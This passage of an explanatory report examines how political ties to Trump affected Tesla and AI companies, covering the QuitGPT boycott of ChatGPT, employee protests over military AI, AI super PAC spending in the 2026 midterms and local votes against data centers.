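Both methods assume that nothing else turned Democratic counties away from Tesla faster than Republican ones. But Democratic counties had bought more Teslas from the beginning. If they ran out of eager new customers sooner, or if competitors' new models appealed especially to their residents, Gillingham and colleagues would have attributed some of those lost sales to Musk. Their estimates also include the effects of everything he did from the Twitter purchase onward, not only his ties to Trump. But the effect grew as he became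 closer to Trump, and in early 2025 Tesla's monthly sales would have been about 150% higher without it.

Later sales are harder to interpret. Tesla registered around 568,000 vehicles in the United States in 2025, about 10% fewer than in 2024, according to Autoblog's *Tesla U.S. Sales Fall for Fourth Straight Month in January* (2026). But federal tax credits for electric cars ended on September 30, 2025, and electric cars' share of new vehicle sales fell from 12% that month to 6% in the first half of 2026, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration (2026). Researchers at UC Davis (2026) attribute more of the decline to traditional carmakers canceling or delaying electric models.

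Tesla's sales fell 8.4% in the first quarter of 2026, while its competitors' electric car sales fell 41%. Tesla's share of the American electric car market therefore rose from 43.2% to 54.2%, InsideEVs reported. Musk's politics may still have been driving customers away, but they can't explain why the whole market shrank.

Republicans didn't replace the Democrats who left Tesla. Tesla became much more popular among Republicans, but they were less likely to want an electric car, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk is winning Republican fans. Can Tesla win them over, too?* (2025). CU Boulder's *Liberals hit the brakes on buying Teslas* (2025) describes survey research that found liberals less willing to buy a Tesla and conservatives not notably more willing. One explanation is that people are quicker to reject a product over one thing they dislike than to buy it for one thing they like.

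AI companies are less exposed than Tesla in that Republicans are not reluctant to use chatbots the way they are to buy electric cars. But AI companies can lose customers faster, because a ChatGPT user can switch to Claude in minutes, while a driver may replace a car only once in several years. Users who leave can also return just as easily.

### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

The QuitGPT campaign began before OpenAI's Pentagon deal and was urging people to cancel their subscriptions by February 10, 2026. DiGiuseppe and Robison link it to left-wing organizers' anger about political donations from AI companies and executives. The large reaction came after February 27, when OpenAI agreed to supply the military hours after Trump banned Anthropic. This timing suggests that the deal angered far more users than the donations had.

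Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on February 28 as on the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). One-star reviews rose 775%. Claude, which had ranked 124th a month earlier, became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and on March 2 it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

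These percentages make the loss look larger than it was. Lee, who works for the app analytics firm Sensor Tower, doesn't give the number of uninstalls, which may be small even after quadrupling. The number of Americans using ChatGPT fell 13% that Saturday but was only 2% lower than the week before, so much of the drop was probably a normal weekend lull. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

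Claude's gains lasted longer than one weekend. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that Claude's share of daily users among the seven leading chatbot apps rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March. Politics is one possible reason, but Anthropic had also just made it easier for people to bring their saved information from other chatbots. Similarweb, another analytics firm, warned that the military dispute might not explain all the growth, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*.

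ChatGPT's share fell from 42% in February to 38.7% in March, if both figures cover the United States, as they appear to. It had been 57% in August, according to Apptopia, so it was already losing an average of 2.5 points a month before the deal, compared with about 3 points in March. The boycott may have slightly sped up a decline that had already begun.

Most of ChatGPT's earlier losses went to Gemini, whose share roughly doubled to 25%. Google had donated to Trump's inauguration and his ballroom, so people who switched to Gemini probably weren't trying to avoid companies with ties to him. Google also benefits from building Gemini into Android phones and its search engine.

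### What did the boycott cost OpenAI?

No public estimate isolates the boycott's effect on OpenAI's revenue, but a rough calculation suggests the loss was modest. QuitGPT claimed more than 1.5 million people had taken action, which could mean canceling a subscription, sharing a message or registering on its website. If 1.5 million people had all permanently canceled $20-a-month subscriptions, OpenAI would have lost $360 million a year, or 3.6% of the $10 billion annual rate its revenue had reached by June 2025.

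The actual loss was probably much smaller, because many participants may never have paid for ChatGPT or may since have come back. Business customers could matter more than individual subscribers, but there is no comparable count of companies that left because of OpenAI's politics.

Anthropic gained paying customers as well as free users. Its app's subscription revenue rose 28% on February 27 and another 25% the next day, according to Lee. This shows that a quarrel with Trump can also attract customers, though the gain was small compared with the billions that Anthropic expected the government's full set of penalties to cost it.

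### Employee protest

By February 27, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The number later reached nearly 900, Fortune (2026) reported. Labor unions and other groups representing workers at Google's parent company, Amazon and Microsoft made similar demands, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

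Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over the dispute. Losing a senior specialist can hurt a company more than losing thousands of free users, but one departure doesn't show that many employees are leaving. The signatories were also a small minority, since Google alone has well over 100,000 employees.

OpenAI signed its deal despite the letter, but within days the company and the Defense Department added limits on domestic surveillance. Pressure from employees and customers may have contributed, although Altman had his own reasons to repair a deal that he admitted looked sloppy. The letter concerned specific military uses of AI, so people who signed it didn't necessarily oppose donations to Trump or joint announcements with him.

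### Gains among Republicans

OpenAI ranked 68th for overall reputation in both 2024 and 2026, according to Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024) and the 2026 results, even though its partisan gap widened. Any loss among Democrats didn't visibly lower the company's overall standing, probably because Republicans came to like it more.

A following in one party can still be less valuable than moderate approval from both. Axios reported that the average partisan gap among the ten companies with the best reputations in 2026 was only 2.3 points. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) ranked Nvidia fourth overall even though its partisan gap had widened, so a company can become more partisan and remain widely admired. But Nvidia sells mainly to other businesses, and few of its customers choose chips to express their politics.

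Other developments also put pressure on trust in AI companies later in 2026. In *AI's trust collapse*, Pandey (2026) pointed to security incidents, opposition to data centers, investors' doubts and Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia. If Democrats now think even less of the industry, its ties to Trump may be only one reason.

The ties could also do the companies more harm when another party takes power. Axios suggested in 2025 that SpaceX's partisan gap could make it harder for the company to win government contracts under Democrats. The same could happen to OpenAI, which wants federal customers and has discussed giving the government a stake. But officials had few alternatives to SpaceX, so they kept buying from it while Musk and Trump were feuding, and a Democratic administration might find some AI companies just as hard to replace.

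## What part did AI money and ties to Trump play in the 2026 elections?

The AI industry's donors spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections and gained little. Super PACs on both sides of the AI regulation debate spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Democrats won both houses in November, and most of the Republicans the super PACs backed in close races lost. Democrats also campaigned against the industry's closeness to Trump, but this is unlikely to be the main reason they won, because they won in so many places.

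### The two camps

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safety rules for advanced AI |
| Known donors | Andreessen Horowitz, its two founders, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and some Anthropic researchers |
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
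| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

Each network has a committee for each party because a major AI bill would normally need votes from both. As a result, the same donors pay for opposite messages. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded a Utah ad saying that Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA" and a Texas ad calling Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also praised or criticized Trump depending on the audience. Many of the ads never mentioned AI.

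The super PAC Leading the Future received $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders, according to Koltai's account of federal filings, though that total may include pledges. It had paid out only about $52 million by the time she wrote, most of it to its two party committees. The whole network had $34 million in cash in late October.

Public First's money is harder to trace. The nonprofit at its center, Public First Action, doesn't have to name its donors, though Anthropic has announced giving it $40 million. Federal filings show that the nonprofit passed $24.3 million to three super PACs. Anthropic stipulated that its money couldn't go toward elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The condition may not matter much, since the nonprofit could pay its staff and lobbyists with Anthropic's money and spend more of other donors'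 money on campaigns.

Leading the Future started with more money, but its opponents spent more. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts $27.9 million spent by committees that favor light regulation and $44.4 million by those that favor stronger rules. Her total is lower than Sataua's because the two used different trackers.

Meta has its own committees, which concentrate on state elections. The American Technology Excellence Project works across the country, and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California works in Meta's home state. Forge the Future Project supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the four had an initial budget of $65 million, more than twice what Leading the Future's side spent on Congress. State races make sense for a company that mainly wants to avoid state AI laws, and they cost less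 than congressional ones. By August, super PACs from both sides of the regulation debate were active in state races, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026).

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million before the midterms. It argues that the industry invested in Trump first, saw a return, and then turned to Congress. The donor lists partly support this, since the Brockmans and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave to both MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future. But the $180 million also includes Anthropic's donations to a group that opposes much of what Trump wants on AI.

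### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was over the Democratic House primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future chose one of the candidates, Alex Bores, as its first target. Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written New York's RAISE Act.

The network spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, Sataua reported. Support from all groups that favor AI safety came to $19 million, according to Fortune (2026). Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on all the year's primaries, so this race accounted for around two-fifths of their spending.

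An early ad attacked the RAISE Act as part of a patchwork of state rules. Later ads focused on Bores's former job at Palantir and accused him of profiting from its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations. Bores said he had quit over that work. The subject suited an electorate that strongly opposes Trump's immigration policy, but it was an odd choice for Leading the Future. One of the group's backers, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir, and the group's largest donors include some of Trump's.

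Bores lost narrowly in June to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won 39% of the vote. It is hard to say how much the ads contributed, because Lasher also had the endorsement of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million on the race. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which supports AI regulation, argued that the attacks had helped Bores by making him better known. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that the backlash brought Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

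Leading the Future gained little on policy even if its ads did defeat Bores. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue the same agenda. Public First didn't get what it wanted either. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune that Public First's supporters had hoped to claim they "elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

A campaign like this can still work as a warning to other legislators. The cryptocurrency industry used this strategy in 2024, when it raised a huge sum and spent it conspicuously against a few opponents. There is little sign that the warning worked here, at least in Congress, where Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced their FRONTIER Act the month after Bores lost. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won his race for the state Senate that June even though the White House had called his AI bill "unfixable".

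### Wins and losses in November

After the New York primary, the AI committees became much more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

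The table shows the best-known general election candidates each network supported, except those Leading the Future backed in safe seats. It draws on Gage's and Sataua's lists.

| Network and party | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, Democrats | Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | None |
| Leading the Future, Republicans | None | Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |
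| Public First, Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | None |
| Public First, Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |

Leading the Future won one of these four races and Public First won five of nine. But all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, so the candidates' party explains the results much better than their position on AI. In Florida's 25th District the networks opposed each other, and Moskowitz, the Democrat, won with support from the network that wants lighter regulation.

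Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, spent only to defeat candidates they considered too close to the industry. All 11 of their general election targets lost, counting Ohio senator Jon Husted twice because both groups opposed him. All but one were Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing, in which Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

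Win rates are a poor measure of influence because committees choose whom to support. A committee that gives money to 90 candidates who each already have a 95% chance of winning should expect about 85 victories, even if its money changes no votes. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found this pattern in the results of Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, which boasted of a success rate of about 92%. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its money went to candidates who lost.

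Money spent on a safe candidate may still be useful. A new member of Congress may remember who helped, and a sitting member may fear becoming the next target. White argues that much of the crypto committees' power came from this fear, and that their losses have reduced it. The same probably applies to Leading the Future, though it says it will stay in politics through 2028 and still has money left.

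AI money most clearly hurt the candidate it supported in South Carolina's Senate race. American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centers, spent $4.8 million on Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points in a state that usually elects Republicans. Graham might have lost anyway, but the spending gave Andrews something to attack.

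### The votes on data centers

Voters had a more direct say on AI in 41 local ballot measures about data centers, and they decided against the industry in 40 of them (Pandey, 2026, *AI's four colliding crises*). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois, together over two-thirds of the total.

In Ohio, voters in Granville, Urbana and three other communities banned data centers outright, while voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin measure requires voters to approve any development that costs more than $450 million. Some of the Illinois votes were only advisory. Only Harwood, North Dakota, rejected its measure, which would have required extra reviews for industrial projects.

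These were mostly small places, and local measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the 40-to-1 result doesn't mean that nearly every American community would vote the same way. But opposition in Ohio extends well beyond the places that voted. The state already had 125 local moratoriums, according to *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026), and 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction in an October poll by Bowling Green State University.

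The data center bans could hurt AI companies more than their committees' election losses did. Trump's order to speed up permits can't force a town to rezone land. After the election, Goldman Sachs told investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned new US data center capacity.

Two prominent Republicans with links to data centers were also voted out, Husted in Ohio and Governor Greg Abbott in Texas. Sherrod Brown, who beat Husted, had called him "the face of data centers". Brown also had the advantages of 18 previous years as an Ohio senator and a very good year for Democrats. White found that he won despite $64 million of crypto spending against him.

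### Did AI decide the election?

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, writes that AI "does not seem to have *decided* people's votes" except in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks that anger over data centers helped the Democrats.

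The best evidence for the second view is an NBC exit poll, cited by Gage, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters can name many major factors, and most who named this one may have voted the same way without it. To show that AI changed the outcome, researchers would have to find that Democrats gained more in places with data center disputes than in similar places without them.

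The two views are closer than they seem. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) suggest in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI touched on issues that did move votes, including the economy, corruption and a sense that the government serves the wealthy. The industry's ties to Trump fit the last two. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, told Curi in October, "The American people hate that Donald Trump is cozying up to tech billionaires". He wanted his party to campaign on the industry's political money as well as on data centers.

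Trump had helped make AI a partisan issue. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* (2026) argued in March that his order against state AI laws had "clarified the ideological alignments around AI" and defined the opposing sides for the campaign. But the effective attacks on particular candidates were usually about data centers, which people can see and blame for their electricity bills. A donation to a president's super PAC affects voters less directly, and it probably served mainly as one more example for those who already thought Trump favored the rich.

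### What a Democratic Congress can do

From January 2027 Democrats will run every committee in both houses, so they can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's consent. Pandey reported that they plan to introduce many AI bills and call leading executives to testify. Committees could also demand records that the administration has refused to release, such as its framework for reviewing frontier models, or ask how the Commerce Department approved Nvidia's sales to China.

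Companies will find these demands harder to resist than the administration will. An official can claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal advice confidential, and a court fight over it can last years. The Justice Department also decides whether to prosecute people who defy Congress, and it is unlikely to prosecute Trump's staff. A company has no such protection, and its emails with the White House may contain much of the same information.

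Spending bills give Democrats another kind of power. Congress could use them to bar the Justice Department from spending money on suing states over their AI laws, or to give the government's testing center a larger budget. Trump can veto a spending bill, but parts of the government shut down without one, so he would have to decide whether to risk a shutdown to block the AI provisions.

Ordinary laws are harder to pass, and a strong AI law would almost certainly need Trump's signature. The day after the election, Hashim estimated that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so if every member voted, they would need 11 Republican senators in total and 29 Republican representatives.

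Hashim thinks Trump might accept stricter AI rules. He expects a bill tougher than the FRONTIER Act to pass early in 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He reasons that Republicans will be less afraid to defy Trump, and that Trump will want to know why he lost. That is a confident forecast, since Trump is unpredictable and has opposed licensing. Democrats may also disagree with one another. Irwin and colleagues point out that many different types of Democrats won, without much of a common program. Trahan, writing in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), argues that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver the safeguards she believes people voted for.

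### Courting Democrats

AI companies and their donors began preparing for this before the election. Leading the Future supported Democrats from the start, and after Bores's defeat its co-founder Josh Vlasto said it would back candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". That wording presents federal preemption in terms friendlier to Democrats than Trump's "minimally burdensome" policy. In October an OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company had engaged with both parties and state governments. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported.

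Hashim expects the companies to soften their opposition to regulation further, both to avoid upsetting the new Congress and because a Democrat could win the presidency in 2028. But they may find it hard to change sides, because Democrats who have just campaigned against the industry's money have good reason to refuse it. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make such money "politically toxic". Some of the industry's allies are also staying close to the Republicans. Irwin and colleagues reported that the directors of Innovation Council Action, another political group, include executives from David Sacks's venture capital firm and an apparent consultant who oversees Vice President JD Vance's donor relations.
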